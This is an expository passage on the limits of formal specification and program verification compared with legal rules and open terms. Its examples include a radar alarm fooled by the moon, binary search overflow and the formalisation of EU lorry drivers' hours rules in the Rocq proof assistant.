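where ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from what stands before it. A simplified version for the warning station would be:

- ***R*:** The alarm sounds only when missiles are approaching.
- ***S*:** The computer sounds the alarm only when the radar picks up strong echoes from above the horizon.
- ***D*:** Only approaching missiles return strong echoes from above the horizon.

If the alarm sounds, then by *S* there are strong echoes, and by *D* there are missiles, so *R* holds. The reasoning is valid, and a programmer could prove that the program satisfies *S* for every possible radar signal. The alarm would still sound at moonrise, because *D* is false. Checking *D* requires knowledge of radar and the sky.

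The designers might repair *S* by having the computer ignore any echo from more than 5,000 kilometres away. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes 2.56 seconds to return, while the echo from a missile within range takes at most 0.03 seconds. But suppose the radar sends a pulse every 0.05 seconds and the computer times each echo from the latest pulse. When the moon's echo arrives, the radar has sent another 51 pulses, the last of them 0.01 seconds earlier, so the computer places the moon 1,500 kilometres away and does not ignore it. The repaired specification relies on a new assumption, that every echo comes from the latest pulse, and the moon makes that assumption false too.

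*R* may be just as doubtful. Smith imagined a chain of instructions in which the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. At the end of the chain, a technician writes a program that distinguishes two volts from four on a particular wire. Smith asked whose intent decides whether that program is correct. A specification language doesn't help answer that question, while legislatures and courts at least have procedures for deciding whose view counts.

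### Binary search and the physical machine

A model can also be wrong about the computer itself. Binary search finds a name in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating this with the other half. If `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still in play, the program computes the middle, rounded to a whole number, as:

```
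middle = (low + high) / 2
```

This is easy to prove correct for mathematical integers. If `low` is no greater than `high`, their sum lies between twice `low` and twice `high`, so half the sum lies between `low` and `high`.

If `low` is 1,500,000,000 and `high` is 1,600,000,000, their sum is 3,100,000,000, but an ordinary 32-bit integer goes up only to 2,147,483,647. In a language such as Java, where sums wrap round, the result is 2<sup>32</sup> too small, or −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, and no list has an entry at a negative position. Lists of up to a billion entries never cause the error, so most testers would not see it. The formula `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the error because it gives the same answer in ordinary arithmetic without forming the large sum. Here it gives 1,550,000,000.

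De Millo and colleagues warned that a programmer whose program has passed a verifier does not know "within what limits it will work". They also feared that designers would remove safeguards they thought a proof had made unnecessary. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program written in it to be verified. Maurer replied that the limits belong in the precondition. He said a proof that ignores the size of the machine's integers is incomplete until someone adds a proof about the compiled program on its actual machine. His answer is enough for binary search, because the precondition can cap the length of the list and the rules of machine arithmetic are short and known. It would not be enough for a radar system, because there is no short, known list of the things that reflect radar.

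The philosopher James Fetzer thought that no such addition could be enough. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that an algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about, whereas a program is a causal model of that structure, and only experience can show how a physical system behaves. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

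In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in their field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that Fetzer had ignored proofs about compilers, operating systems and circuits. Fetzer replied that he was criticizing the view of Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of program proofs. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is never conclusive.

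Fetzer's criticism does not fit Hoare well, because Hoare's 1969 article already made every proof conditional on the implementation. Fetzer's claim also fails if taken literally. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, points out that a specification may be true whatever happens, in which case a one-step proof covers any program on any machine. Fetzer's claim still holds for specifications that a physical event could violate. No proof about the withdrawal program prevents a worn roller from feeding out two notes instead of one. In his reply to the ten, Fetzer said only that people should not pursue verification in the false belief that it guarantees performance. His critics agreed, and the remaining dispute was mostly about whether anybody held that belief.

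### Can anyone certify that the gaps are closed?

The AI researcher John McCarthy also joined the debate with *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), which traces program proofs back to Turing and John von Neumann. Years earlier he had described what he called the qualification problem, which affects any attempt to write down *D*. The conditions under which an action has its intended result form a list with no natural end. In one of his examples, a puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. Anyone who solves it assumes that the boat has oars and doesn't leak, although the puzzle mentions neither. Likewise, a cash machine pays out a covered withdrawal only if it holds enough notes, has power, can reach the bank's computer, and has nothing blocking its slot.

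McCarthy proposed a formal rule, circumscription, which roughly lets a reasoner assume that nothing interferes except what the known facts imply. The reasoner can then solve the puzzle without listing every possible mishap. But the conclusion no longer follows once the reasoner learns of a leak, so the rule does not guarantee it.

Krentsel and colleagues cite the qualification problem, along with the economics of incomplete contracts, in support of their claim that nobody can in general certify the requirement gap or the model gap closed. To certify the requirement gap closed, one would have to show that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the people responsible would accept. One way would be to ask those people about every possible case. Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why this fails:

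- People can often judge a concrete case without being able to state the rule they are applying.
- They find out what they want as cases arise. A manager may realise that large refunds need a person's approval only after an AI agent has paid the first four-figure one.
- A list of every case would require a complete description of the world.

Replacing the people with a program that predicts their judgments does not help, because the program can match every past judgment and still be wrong about the next one.

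The argument about the model gap is that no reasoning inside a model can establish that the model omits nothing important. A larger model has the same problem, as the repaired radar specification did. Engineers can instead test the program in the real world, but some conditions, such as a large outage or a break-in, are too costly or dangerous to stage. The world also changes after such tests, partly because people adapt to the program.

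This second argument is firmer. The first assumes that the people responsible already have a view for the requirements to match. They may have no view on a case that nobody has imagined, and then somebody has to decide on one rather than discover it. Both arguments concern only whether anyone can certify that the gap is closed. The gap may still be small, and Krentsel and colleagues spend much of their paper on ways to narrow it.

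Krentsel and colleagues exempt the 8-bit adder from both arguments by stipulating that the people responsible want only correct sums and that fixed Boolean rules determine every output. Fetzer's distinction limits even this case, because the Boolean rules describe a circuit diagram, and a chip follows them only while its transistors work. Krentsel and colleagues therefore exclude faults from what they regard as certified. They consider mathematics the clearest exception, since there the relevant world is the formal system itself.

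### Tests, statutes and the use of writing the formula

Most of these objections also apply to tests and legal texts. A tester has to know the right answer for each test and gets it from somebody's statement of the requirement. Engineers who had not thought of the moon would not have tested for it either. A regulation telling operators to raise the alarm "only in the event of an attack" would contain no false statement about echoes, but the operators would still need to know whether an echo indicated an attack.

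The three methods fail in different ways. A test runs the compiled program on a real machine, so it checks the compiler and hardware along with the program, but only for the inputs somebody tried. A proof covers every input, but only within the model. People who apply a rule can use facts that nobody wrote into it, as the officials did in 1960 when they took account of Khrushchev's visit. Smith argued that designers who let people override the system can prove little about what the whole will do, while those who don't lose the protection that worked in 1960. He mentioned the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the design let operators intervene and they did so wrongly.

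Writing a formal specification can also improve the requirement before anyone proves anything. Krentsel and colleagues list four sources of a requirement gap: ambiguity, conflict, omission and change. Formal languages help most with ambiguity. A network team and a billing department may interpret "Prioritize VIP traffic" differently, and whoever writes the formula has to define "VIP", which can reveal the disagreement. Tools can also detect some conflicts. If every request must be encrypted, which takes two milliseconds, and answered within one, a tool can report that no program meets both requirements.

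Omissions are harder to deal with, because formal notation exposes only some of them. In Maurer's example of a cheque for $0.00, an author who writes "for every customer with a credit of *c*, send a cheque for *c*" has to give a range for *c*, and choosing between *c* ≥ 0 and *c* > 0 raises the case of zero. But no notation would lead an author to mention the moon. Change can even make a formal specification a burden, because somebody must revise the formula and the proof as well as the program.

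Krentsel and colleagues propose searching for concrete examples to deal with ambiguities and cases nobody foresaw. Before a program goes into use, AI agents would construct cases in which two plausible readings of the requirements lead to different results, and ask the people responsible to choose. Once the program is in use, the system would refer a case to those people whenever their earlier answers gave no clear guidance.

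## Why laws use open terms, and what is said against them

Legislatures have long left some cases for people to decide when they arise, which is similar to what Krentsel and colleagues propose for software. A statute that requires motorists to drive at "a reasonable speed" postpones part of the decision until a judge has heard about the road, weather and traffic at the time. Lawyers call such a provision a standard, whereas a limit of 90 km/h is a rule because its content is fully specified before anyone drives.

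### Ninety kilometres an hour, or a reasonable speed

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. A legislature gives a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to study roads and accidents before settling on a limit of 90. A standard costs more to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and the court has to hear evidence in every case. Suppose the study costs a million euros, and each speeding case costs 10 euros to decide under the rule and 500 under the standard. The rule is cheaper overall from the 2,041st case. Speeding is common enough to justify such a study, but a kind of accident that happens once in ten years may not be.

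By this calculation, software makes rules more attractive because a program applies a rule at almost no cost per case, but it does not reduce the cost of deciding what the rule should be.

The usual complaint about rules is that they fit some cases badly. A motorist can obey the speed limit on black ice and endanger everyone nearby, while another breaks it on an empty road with an injured child in the back. A judge applying "a reasonable speed" could treat both drivers sensibly, but neither would know the result in advance. From 1995 to 1999, Montana had no numerical daytime limit for cars and required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. In 1998 the state's supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles an hour (137 km/h). It held the provision unconstitutionally vague because ordinary motorists could not tell which speeds it prohibited. The legislature then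 set a limit of 75 miles an hour.

However, bad fit is mostly a problem with simple rules. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when the detail is supplied. A legislature could set speed limits of 90 for dry roads, 70 for rain and 40 for ice, and a judge could apply "reasonable" as crudely as a single fixed limit. Computers are good at applying long tables of such rules, but even a long table covers only the conditions its drafters thought of.

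### Vehicles in the park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason why no author can think of every case, which he called the "porosity of concepts" in German and which became "open texture" in English. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains the term to mean that however tightly people define an expression, there are still possible cases, some of them remote, where the question of whether it applies has no right answer. Waismann's examples include a gigantic cat and radioactive gold, according to Zeifert in *Rethinking Hart*. Suppose a metal passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a previously unseen kind of radiation. A contract for the delivery of "gold" doesn't settle whether the buyer must accept it.

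A term has open texture if an unforeseen case could make its application unclear, even when people agree on how to apply it now. "Gold" is an example, since people agree about nearly every actual piece of gold. "Heap" is vague because people already use it loosely. The word "mother" caused courts little trouble until medicine allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traced this uncertainty to two limits on lawmakers. They can't foresee every combination of facts that will arise, so their aim is also partly unsettled. Lawmakers who wanted a quiet park but never thought of a child's electric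 car have not decided how much quiet they would give up for the child's pleasure.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that a rule's purpose matters even when the word plainly applies. He imagined veterans who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but a ban meant to protect walkers from traffic has little reason to cover it.

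Waismann suggested that mathematical concepts are "closed", although Shapiro (2025) considers that not quite right. Nineteenth-century mathematicians, for instance, disagreed about whether a solid with a hole through it counts as a polyhedron. Once a formal specification has defined its terms, such doubts are hidden, because the formula gives an answer even for cases its author never considered, and nobody notices that those cases needed a decision. For example, the specification for an automatic park gate might define a vehicle as anything that has a motor and weighs more than 20 kilograms. The gate will then classify every object correctly by that definition, and it will shut out people in electric wheelchairs.

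A word's meaning can be limited without a definition. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises Waismann for seeming to think otherwise. When a court lets a wheelchair into the park, it marks part of the boundary of "vehicle", and the next court can reason from that example.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists have reached a similar view by studying the cost of writing complete contracts. Incomplete-contract theory, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that contracts omit much of what could happen. The parties may fail to foresee an event or find it too expensive to describe. They may also know that no court could check the relevant facts, such as whether a programmer tried hard. The theory therefore focuses on who has the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover, and treats this right as the main benefit of ownership.

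Suppose a bank pays a firm to write the program for its cash machines, and three years later the central bank issues a banknote of a new size, which the contract doesn't mention. If the firm owns the source code, it can charge almost any price for the change because nobody else may make it, whereas a bank that owned the code could hire another programmer. A short clause giving the bank ownership therefore avoids the problem, and takes far less work to write than a contract that covers every contingency.

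A gap of this kind can be deliberate, unlike open texture. If an event has one chance in a thousand of happening, deciding about it now may take more work than arguing about it later. The same reasoning largely applies to a formal specification for a system that will run for years. The formula doesn't specify who may change it, so the bank and the firm need to agree on that.

### What courts and officials add to a text

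Laws can use open terms because there are people to apply them. At a park with a sign and a warden instead of a gate, the warden can let an ambulance through without consulting anyone. If he fines a woman in an electric wheelchair, the park authority has to tell her which provision and facts it relied on. She can appeal to a court independent of the authority. The court may consider the purpose of the ban, decide that it does not cover wheelchairs, and order a refund. Wardens then know how to treat the next wheelchair. The gate's specification does not provide for discretion, explanations or appeals, although the gate's owners could add some of these around it.

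Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that this protection depends on legal text being open to more than one reading. Whoever applies the text therefore has to give reasons for choosing one reading, and the person affected can contest those reasons. An independent court then settles the dispute. In Hildebrandt's account of the rule of law, neither the legislature nor the administration has the last word on what a law means.

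Hildebrandt uses "code-driven law" to mean legal norms or policies written as computer code. One example is a system that stops benefit payments to anyone whose estimated probability of fraud exceeds a preset threshold. Writing such code requires removing every ambiguity from the norm, which means interpreting it before any case has come up. If the code also executes itself, enactment, interpretation and application all happen "in one stroke". Hildebrandt says that code "freezes the future" because it cannot adapt to unforeseen circumstances.

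Those circumstances are harder to foresee because people react to rules. Once people know that something depends on a measurement, they adjust to it, which makes it a worse measurement. If the park gate admits motorised objects of up to 20 kilograms, manufacturers have a reason to sell fast scooters that weigh 19.

Programmers could respond by adding exceptions, but Hildebrandt expects the resulting decision trees to keep growing without ever covering every new situation. The alternative is to let people appeal on grounds such as unreasonableness, which puts open terms back into the system. Hildebrandt also fears that if many people went to court over automated decisions, the promised savings would shrink, and a legislature might restrict appeals to recover them, which could let officials apply arbitrary norms with perfect consistency.

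Describing code as frozen exaggerates how much it differs from statutes. A posted speed limit does not adapt to icy roads either, and a ministry can often change a program faster than a parliament can amend a law. With a speed limit, however, a police officer may decline to issue a fine and a judge may cancel it. Hildebrandt's argument is therefore strongest against programs that act on their own and leave the people affected with no one to appeal to.

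Hildebrandt wants legal protections built into code, an approach the chapter calls "legal protection by design". Designers would build in an effective right of appeal, an explanation of how the system works and a legal justification for each decision. The last two are easy to confuse. "The gate measured a motor and 31 kilograms" explains why the barrier stayed down, but a justification would have to show that the park's by-law covers wheelchairs.

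### Should code have to meet the standards of law?

Companies write much of the code that restricts people, and they do so without oversight from a parliament or constitutional court. Diver, a legal scholar and former web developer, argues in *Digisprudence* (2022) that anyone who shapes citizens' behaviour in a democracy must do so legitimately, and that firms should not release code that fails this test, because checking its effects afterwards is too late. The book treats the software company as a kind of legislature and examines the methods and editing tools programmers use to "enact" their rules.

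Diver proposes design standards to counter the troubling features of code. Because code's rules are rigid, designers should build in choice. Because code is opaque, they should disclose who made it, for what purpose and how it operates. Code acts immediately, so they should build in delay, and it is hard to alter once it is running, so it needs oversight. Contestability ranks above all of these standards, and includes giving courts the evidence to examine what the code did. At the park, a button to call a warden would offer some choice, and a notice could name the person who chose the 20-kilogram figure.

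These standards suit programs that govern their users better than they suit other programs. If a cash machine let customers choose whether the balance limit applied to them, the limit would have no effect, and a delay in a car's brakes would be dangerous. The standards are also deliberately formal. Diver applies them whatever the code is for, so a firm could satisfy all of them and still write a foolish number into its code.

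Some legal theorists expect code to replace law altogether. William Lucy wrote in 2022 of the "death of law", and Roger Brownsword has described "technological management", in which the environment makes violations impossible. His example is a golf cart whose satellite positioning prevents it from leaving the permitted path. On this view, the cart doesn't work through norms at all, because it no longer involves a rule about what players ought to do.

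Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, reply that the norms now apply to different people. The old rule penalised players who left the path, while the new arrangement guides whoever is responsible for the cart's settings. State law has long worked this way. Safety standards for buildings and vehicles prescribe in detail what builders and manufacturers must do, and so constrain the people who later use the products. Ződi and Bódig see code as a continuation of such compliance rules and call the prospect of its total domination "premature at best".

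They do not assume that the state will stay in control. Regulators lack money and technical expertise, and often leave substantive choices to the companies they regulate. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to run a complaints procedure and give reasons for their decisions, but largely leaves the platforms to work out how far freedom of expression extends under their own rules.

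This reply weakens the strong claim that people must control software through formal languages, because it shows that law can control software through the people who make and own it. But the makers still have to turn the law's words into code, so when a statute requires "appropriate technical measures", engineers decide which measures are appropriate.

### What happens when software has to apply an open term

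The case against open terms begins with the fact that a program cannot apply the word "reasonable" as it stands. If a ministry orders cameras to enforce "a reasonable speed", a programmer has to turn the word into a number or a formula. Drivers then face a fixed rule that parliament never debated and that they may have no way to find out. This freezes the future just as Hildebrandt feared, and an unelected, anonymous employee has chosen the rule.

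*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for computational law, meaning law that software is supposed to apply by deciding cases automatically. When the text is ambiguous, the programmer chooses a reading, and often only the programmer knows which one and why. A private contractor who writes the code may have a conflict of interest, and intellectual property rights may keep the code from the public. Guintchev and colleagues use an EU article on lorry drivers' hours to show that terms the law itself defines, and not only words like "reasonable", can leave such choices open.

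Open terms also make it harder to treat like cases alike. Judges who disagree about a reasonable speed give reasons, and a higher court can bring them into line, but two programs may produce different results for years without anyone noticing. Guintchev and colleagues point out that authorities across Europe check lorry drivers' hours with different private software. A driver's record could therefore pass in one country and lead to a fine in another, although the same law applies in both.

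No one can prove that a program obeys an open term, either. The proof about the bank's withdrawal program worked because *a* ≤ *b* has a mathematical meaning. No such proof could show that the cameras catch only unreasonable drivers, because "unreasonable" has no mathematical meaning. Guintchev and colleagues insist that this is true of natural language in general, since there can be no mathematical proof of correctness without a formal specification.

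These objections are strong for any law that software will apply anyway. Someone will have to give the open term a fixed meaning, and a legislature acting in public is better placed to do that than a private contractor working out of view. Hildebrandt partly agrees, holding that such choices belong to the people and the courts rather than to software developers. But the first two objections support clear rules more than formal languages, because a rule such as "90 km/h" is already clear in ordinary English. Only the proof requires a formal language, though one also helps with ambiguities that English readers overlook, such as the one in the bank's clause about minors and visitors without identification.

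The objections carry less weight where the legislature has no settled view. A legislature forced to choose a number might choose a worse one than a court would after hearing a few real cases.

### Five legal principles

Guintchev and colleagues compare natural and formal language on five principles of European law, which they define in deliberately simple terms. They consider only decisions that a conventional program could sensibly make, which excludes those where officials have discretion. They don't recommend either language. Below is a summary of their findings.

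| Principle | A law in natural language | A law in formal language |
|---|---|---|
| **Legality:** authorities act on the basis of the law and in accordance with it | Fits the way legislatures work, but may hand interpretation to programmers or contractors without any legal procedure | Gives every implementer the same text and allows proofs, but it is unclear who may issue it, and most officials cannot read it |
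| **Legal certainty:** people can foresee the legal consequences of what they do | Uses familiar words, but some have technical meanings that differ from everyday ones, and others remain underspecified | Has one meaning, which most citizens cannot understand |
| **Prohibition of arbitrariness:** no decision lacks a sufficient basis, is disproportionate or is plainly wrong | Programmers settle ambiguities without justifying their choice | The same facts always lead to the same decision |
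| **Motivation:** authorities give the legal and factual reasons for a decision | Supplies words for the reasons, but these may not match what the software did | Shows what the software does, but not why the decision was right in this case; a proof helps a little |
| **Clarity:** citizens can easily understand regulations and decisions | Citizens can read the law, but the software that applies it may be a black box | Citizens can read neither the law nor, in many cases, the data behind the decision |

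The favourable conclusion about arbitrariness is too strong. An ordinary program written from an English text also gives the same answer to the same facts each time. A shared formal text adds agreement between different programs, but only if the specification leaves nothing open. The sorting specification, for example, allowed two correct programs to arrange equal withdrawals differently. More importantly, the definition of arbitrariness covers disproportionate or plainly wrong decisions, which a consistent rule can produce. The park gate's treatment of wheelchair users is disproportionate even though it turns away every wheelchair.

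Hildebrandt's account of motivation leaves out a weakness of natural language. An authority can write a convincing letter justifying its decision from the words of the statute, even if its program followed a different reading. The recipient then argues about the statute's text without seeing the rule the program applied. With a published formal specification, both sides at least know what the program was supposed to do, but they still lack a reason why that rule is right for this person.

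The strongest objections to formal law concern legal certainty and clarity, because few people can read it. Guintchev and colleagues suggest that public certification of the software could partly make up for this, since citizens would know how the system ought to behave without following the proof. An authority could also publish the program, so that a lorry driver could check whether next week's planned hours are legal without reading a formula. This would help less if the driver wanted to argue that the program's answer was wrong.

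## Laws and contracts translated into formal languages

The rules on lorry drivers' hours are a good test case for formal law because software already applies them. Lorries in the EU carry a tachograph, which records when the vehicle moves. At a roadside check, police read the record with a program that reports violations, and the driver may have to pay a fine on the spot. *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (Müller and Joosten, 2023) notes that two months of records contain 87,840 minutes, each classed as driving, rest or other work, so only an algorithm can assess them.

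Joosten, a logician at the University of Barcelona, has spent years translating these rules into formal languages with various collaborators. In one of these collaborations, Guintchev and colleagues compared five legal principles, using Article 6(1) of Regulation 561/2006 as their example. The article limits daily driving time to nine hours but lets a driver extend it to ten hours "not more than twice during the week".

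### Article 6(1) in two lines

Guintchev and colleagues wrote the article in Gallina, the language in which users of the Rocq proof assistant state their definitions. With some of the names made plainer, their version is:

```
Definition article6_1 (drives : list time) : bool :=
  is_weeklyDP drives ==> all at_most_10 drives && count over_9 drives <= 2.
```

| Part | In words |
|---|---|
| `article6_1` | The name of the rule, which is a function from an input to an output |
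| `drives : list time` | The input, a list of durations, one for each daily driving time |
| `: bool` | The output, which is either true (lawful) or false (unlawful) |
| `is_weeklyDP drives ==>` | If the input is a proper list of one week's driving times, then the rest must hold |
| `all at_most_10 drives` | Every duration in the list is at most 10 hours |
| `&&` | And |
| `count over_9 drives <= 2` | At most two durations in the list are longer than 9 hours |

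If a driver drives 10, 8, 10 and 8 hours in a week, no duration exceeds 10 and two exceed 9, so the function returns true. With a third ten-hour drive, three durations exceed 9, so the function returns false.

The two lines depend on other definitions, which Guintchev and colleagues assume already exist. They define one of these, `time`, in whole hours to keep the example simple, though they think minutes would suit the regulation better. With whole hours, somebody has to round a drive of 10 hours and 40 minutes, and the formula accepts the drive if they round down to 10. In minutes, the same drive is 640, which exceeds the limit of 600.

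Another is `is_weeklyDP`, which tests whether the list has the right form. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If a mistake in `is_weeklyDP` makes it reject a valid list, `article6_1` therefore returns true even if the list contains a 14-hour drive, and the program misses the offence without giving an error message.

The list "10, 8, 10, 8" also contains no dates, so no function of the list alone can check which drives took place in which week. Somebody has to sort the drives into weeks before the formula applies.

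*When logic lays down the law* (2018), an earlier paper that Joosten co-wrote, gives an example formula that limits driving time to ten hours a day. The formula is deliberately simple and leaves out both the nine-hour limit and the two extensions. A program that let drivers drive ten hours every day would satisfy it, and a proof assistant would confirm this.

### A drive across Sunday midnight

The regulation defines a week as the time from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday. Daily driving time is the total driving time between the end of one daily rest and the start of the next, or between a daily rest and a weekly one. Because it is measured between rests rather than by calendar day, a daily driving time can begin in one week and end in the next.

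Article 6(1) does not settle which week a drive belongs to when it starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning. Suppose a driver has driven 10 hours on Tuesday, 8 on Wednesday, 10 on Thursday and 8 on Friday. After a rest, the driver sets off at eight on Sunday evening and arrives on Monday morning, having driven for 10 hours with the required breaks. If this drive belongs to the week that is ending, that week has three 10-hour drives and the driver has broken the law. If it belongs to the new week, the old week has only two, which is lawful, and the driver has one extension left for the new week.

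*Le Nozze di Giustizia* (Joosten and Montoya García, 2024) reports that programs for reading tachographs "seem to make different choices" about which week a drive belongs to when it spans two. Some let the user choose the week or have the program pick the one that gives the smallest fine. Müller and Joosten's formalisation always assigns the drive to the week it ends in.

The choice can affect many later weeks. If the first week is full, with two ten-hour drives already, the drive across midnight has to count in the second. If the second week has one ten-hour drive of its own, it is now full too, so another ten-hour drive across the next Sunday midnight has to count in the third. This continues until a week has room. If a week with two ten-hour drives of its own comes first, no way of assigning the drives to weeks makes the whole series lawful.

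The definition of daily driving time also omits driving between two weekly rests. A driver could return from one weekly rest, drive three stretches of four and a half hours with 45-minute breaks between them, and then start another weekly rest. Joosten and Montoya García point out that, read literally, these 13.5 hours are not daily driving time, so Article 6(1) doesn't limit them. A new driver also has no daily driving time on the first day, because no earlier rest is on record. A judge would have little trouble with either case, but a programmer has to decide how the program handles them.

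### An offence that no single week contains

The rules on weekly rest have a stranger consequence, which de Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Order Traffic Fine*, worked out. A regular weekly rest lasts at least 45 hours. In any two consecutive weeks, a driver may reduce one of the two rests to as little as 24 hours, but has to make up the missing hours in one block by the end of the third week after. Here is the total rest of a driver over six weeks, leaving aside the ordinary daily rests:

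| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of rest | 44 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 24 | 45 |

The driver owes one hour of rest from week 1 and has to take it in week 2, 3 or 4. Each of those weeks has exactly 45 hours of rest, so using one hour to make up for week 1 leaves a weekly rest of 44 hours, which is a reduced rest. Week 2 can't have a reduced rest because week 1 already has one, and week 4 can't because week 5 does. The driver therefore has to use week 3, and then owes an hour from that week, which must be taken by the end of week 6. Week 4 is still unavailable, week 5 has no hour to spare, and week 6 can't have a reduced rest right after week 5, so the six weeks are unlawful.

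If an inspector sees only weeks 1 to 5, the record is lawful, because the driver may still make up all the missing hours later. Weeks 2 to 6 are also lawful on their own. Adding more 45-hour weeks in the middle can put the first and last weeks any distance apart, and the offence still shows only when both are checked together. De Almeida Borges and colleagues remark that this is not a good feature for a law.

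A committee would be unlikely to choose this effect on purpose or to notice it by rereading the English text. If one accepts the group's reading of the articles, the formal analysis gave an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and readers can check the six weeks themselves.

### Which week did the legislature mean?

The drive across midnight is different. The analysis shows that the text permits two readings and what follows from each, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

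A lawyer would look for reasons elsewhere in the regulation. Article 8(9) allows a weekly rest that falls in two weeks to count in either, but not in both. One could argue by analogy that drivers may also choose where a long drive counts, or equally that the legislature would have included such a choice in Article 6(1) if it had intended one. The regulation's purpose of keeping tired drivers off the road favours neither reading, since both allow three long drives close together. The driver may already have done two in the days before the Sunday drive if it counts in the new week, or may do two more in the days after if it counts in the old one. A defence lawyer might add that doubts about a penalty should benefit the accused, which supports the software that minimises the fine.

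A court could accept any of these arguments, and the legislature could end the dispute with one sentence in English, such as "A driving time that falls in two weeks counts in the week in which it ends." Once somebody with authority has made that choice, a formal specification can convey it to every manufacturer in the same form. If Guintchev and colleagues had published their formula as law without that choice, the programmers who build the list of drives would still have had to make it.

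Some phrases are easier to interpret, but a literal program can still misapply them. A driver must make up reduced rest "before the end of the third week following". *When logic lays down the law* points out that this sets a latest date but no earliest one, so extra rest taken three years ago would satisfy it. That obviously defeats the purpose, but it is less clear whether a driver who expects a hard week may take the extra rest the week before.

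### Thirty-one seconds of driving

A tachograph has to compute the driver's hours, which the discussion so far has taken as given. It records activity by the second, while the driving rules work in minutes. Under Regulation 2016/799, a minute counts as driving if the minutes directly before and after it are driving. Any other minute counts as the activity with the longest unbroken stretch in it.

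Small differences can therefore change the total driving time in odd ways. In an example from Joosten and Montoya García, a driver who drives for an hour, stops for one minute and drives for another hour has driven for 121 minutes, because the stop counts as driving. If the stop lasts two minutes, the total is 120. The law requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. A driver who repeatedly drives for one minute, stops for two and drives for one more reaches that limit, and so needs the 45-minute break, only after 135 repetitions, which take nine hours.

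When each minute starts also matters. Suppose a lorry in a queue moves for 31 seconds, stands for 29, and repeats this for five hours.

- **The minutes begin when the lorry starts to move.** Each contains 31 seconds of driving and then 29 of standing. The longest stretch is driving, so the record shows five hours of driving without a break, which is illegal.
- **The minutes begin 27 seconds later.** Each contains 4 seconds of driving, 29 of standing and 27 of driving. The longest stretch is standing, so the record shows five hours of rest.

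The difference of 27 seconds comes from leap seconds, which timekeepers have occasionally added since 1972 to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. The regulations prescribe UTC, the world's standard time, which includes leap seconds. Joosten and Montoya García report that all tachographs use Unix time, a count of seconds since the start of 1970 that leaves out leap seconds. They describe a five-hour pattern that counts as rest under one system and driving under the other.

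Their explanation needs a qualification, because a normal Unix clock leaves leap seconds out of its count to keep its minutes in step with UTC. Counting leap seconds and leaving them out each work well by themselves, but the shift arises when one program writes a timestamp without leap seconds and another reads it as a count that includes them.

Joosten and Montoya García acknowledge that the pattern is artificial, but they also mention differences of around 8 per cent in real recorded driving time. Joosten gave the same figure, as an upper limit, in the University of Barcelona's *UB researchers design an error-free software*. Neither text gives the number of records compared or the typical difference, so the figure shows that the effect can occur in practice but not how often it leads to a wrong fine.

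Leap seconds even affect the definition of a week. Guintchev and colleagues ask whether 24:00 on a Sunday would exist if timekeepers removed a second at the end of that day. If not, a program that applied the definition literally might let the week run for another seven days. They also note that 24:00 is by convention another name for 00:00 on Monday, which removes the problem. Timekeepers have so far only added seconds. According to *Why Synchronized Time is a Fiction* (2026), an international conference voted in 2022 to abolish leap seconds by 2035. Programs that read old records will still need to account for them.

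### Fines, courts and a verified library

Joosten's (2022) slides, *Legal certified software through proof assistants*, list his team's findings on these regulations: commercial programs implement the rules differently, the regulation's translations into different languages don't fully agree, and drivers have successfully contested "tons of fines". The slides don't give the number of programs or fines. The group also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it works with Formal Vindications, a company that develops legal software for road transport. *When logic lays down the law* discloses that the company paid for some of the research. Independent figures on the fines would therefore be useful, though the commercial interest is no reason to doubt the six-week example.

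Joosten reports that in 2019 a court in Valladolid, Spain, overturned a fine because the software behind it had no official approval. A court can therefore protect a driver from a program without working out which interpretation of the regulation the program implements, but the next driver still won't know which interpretation is right.

The group chose to start with a part of the problem that seemed to need no legal interpretation. It wrote a software library for calculating with time and proved it correct in Rocq. The library converts calendar times into timestamps and back, and does arithmetic such as adding five minutes to 10:20. The group first wrote its proofs using a slow but simple representation of numbers, then proved that a processor's faster numbers give the same results. For some statements, the best proof it found was to have the computer check every case, such as all 120,000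 pairs of a number below 400 and a number below 300.

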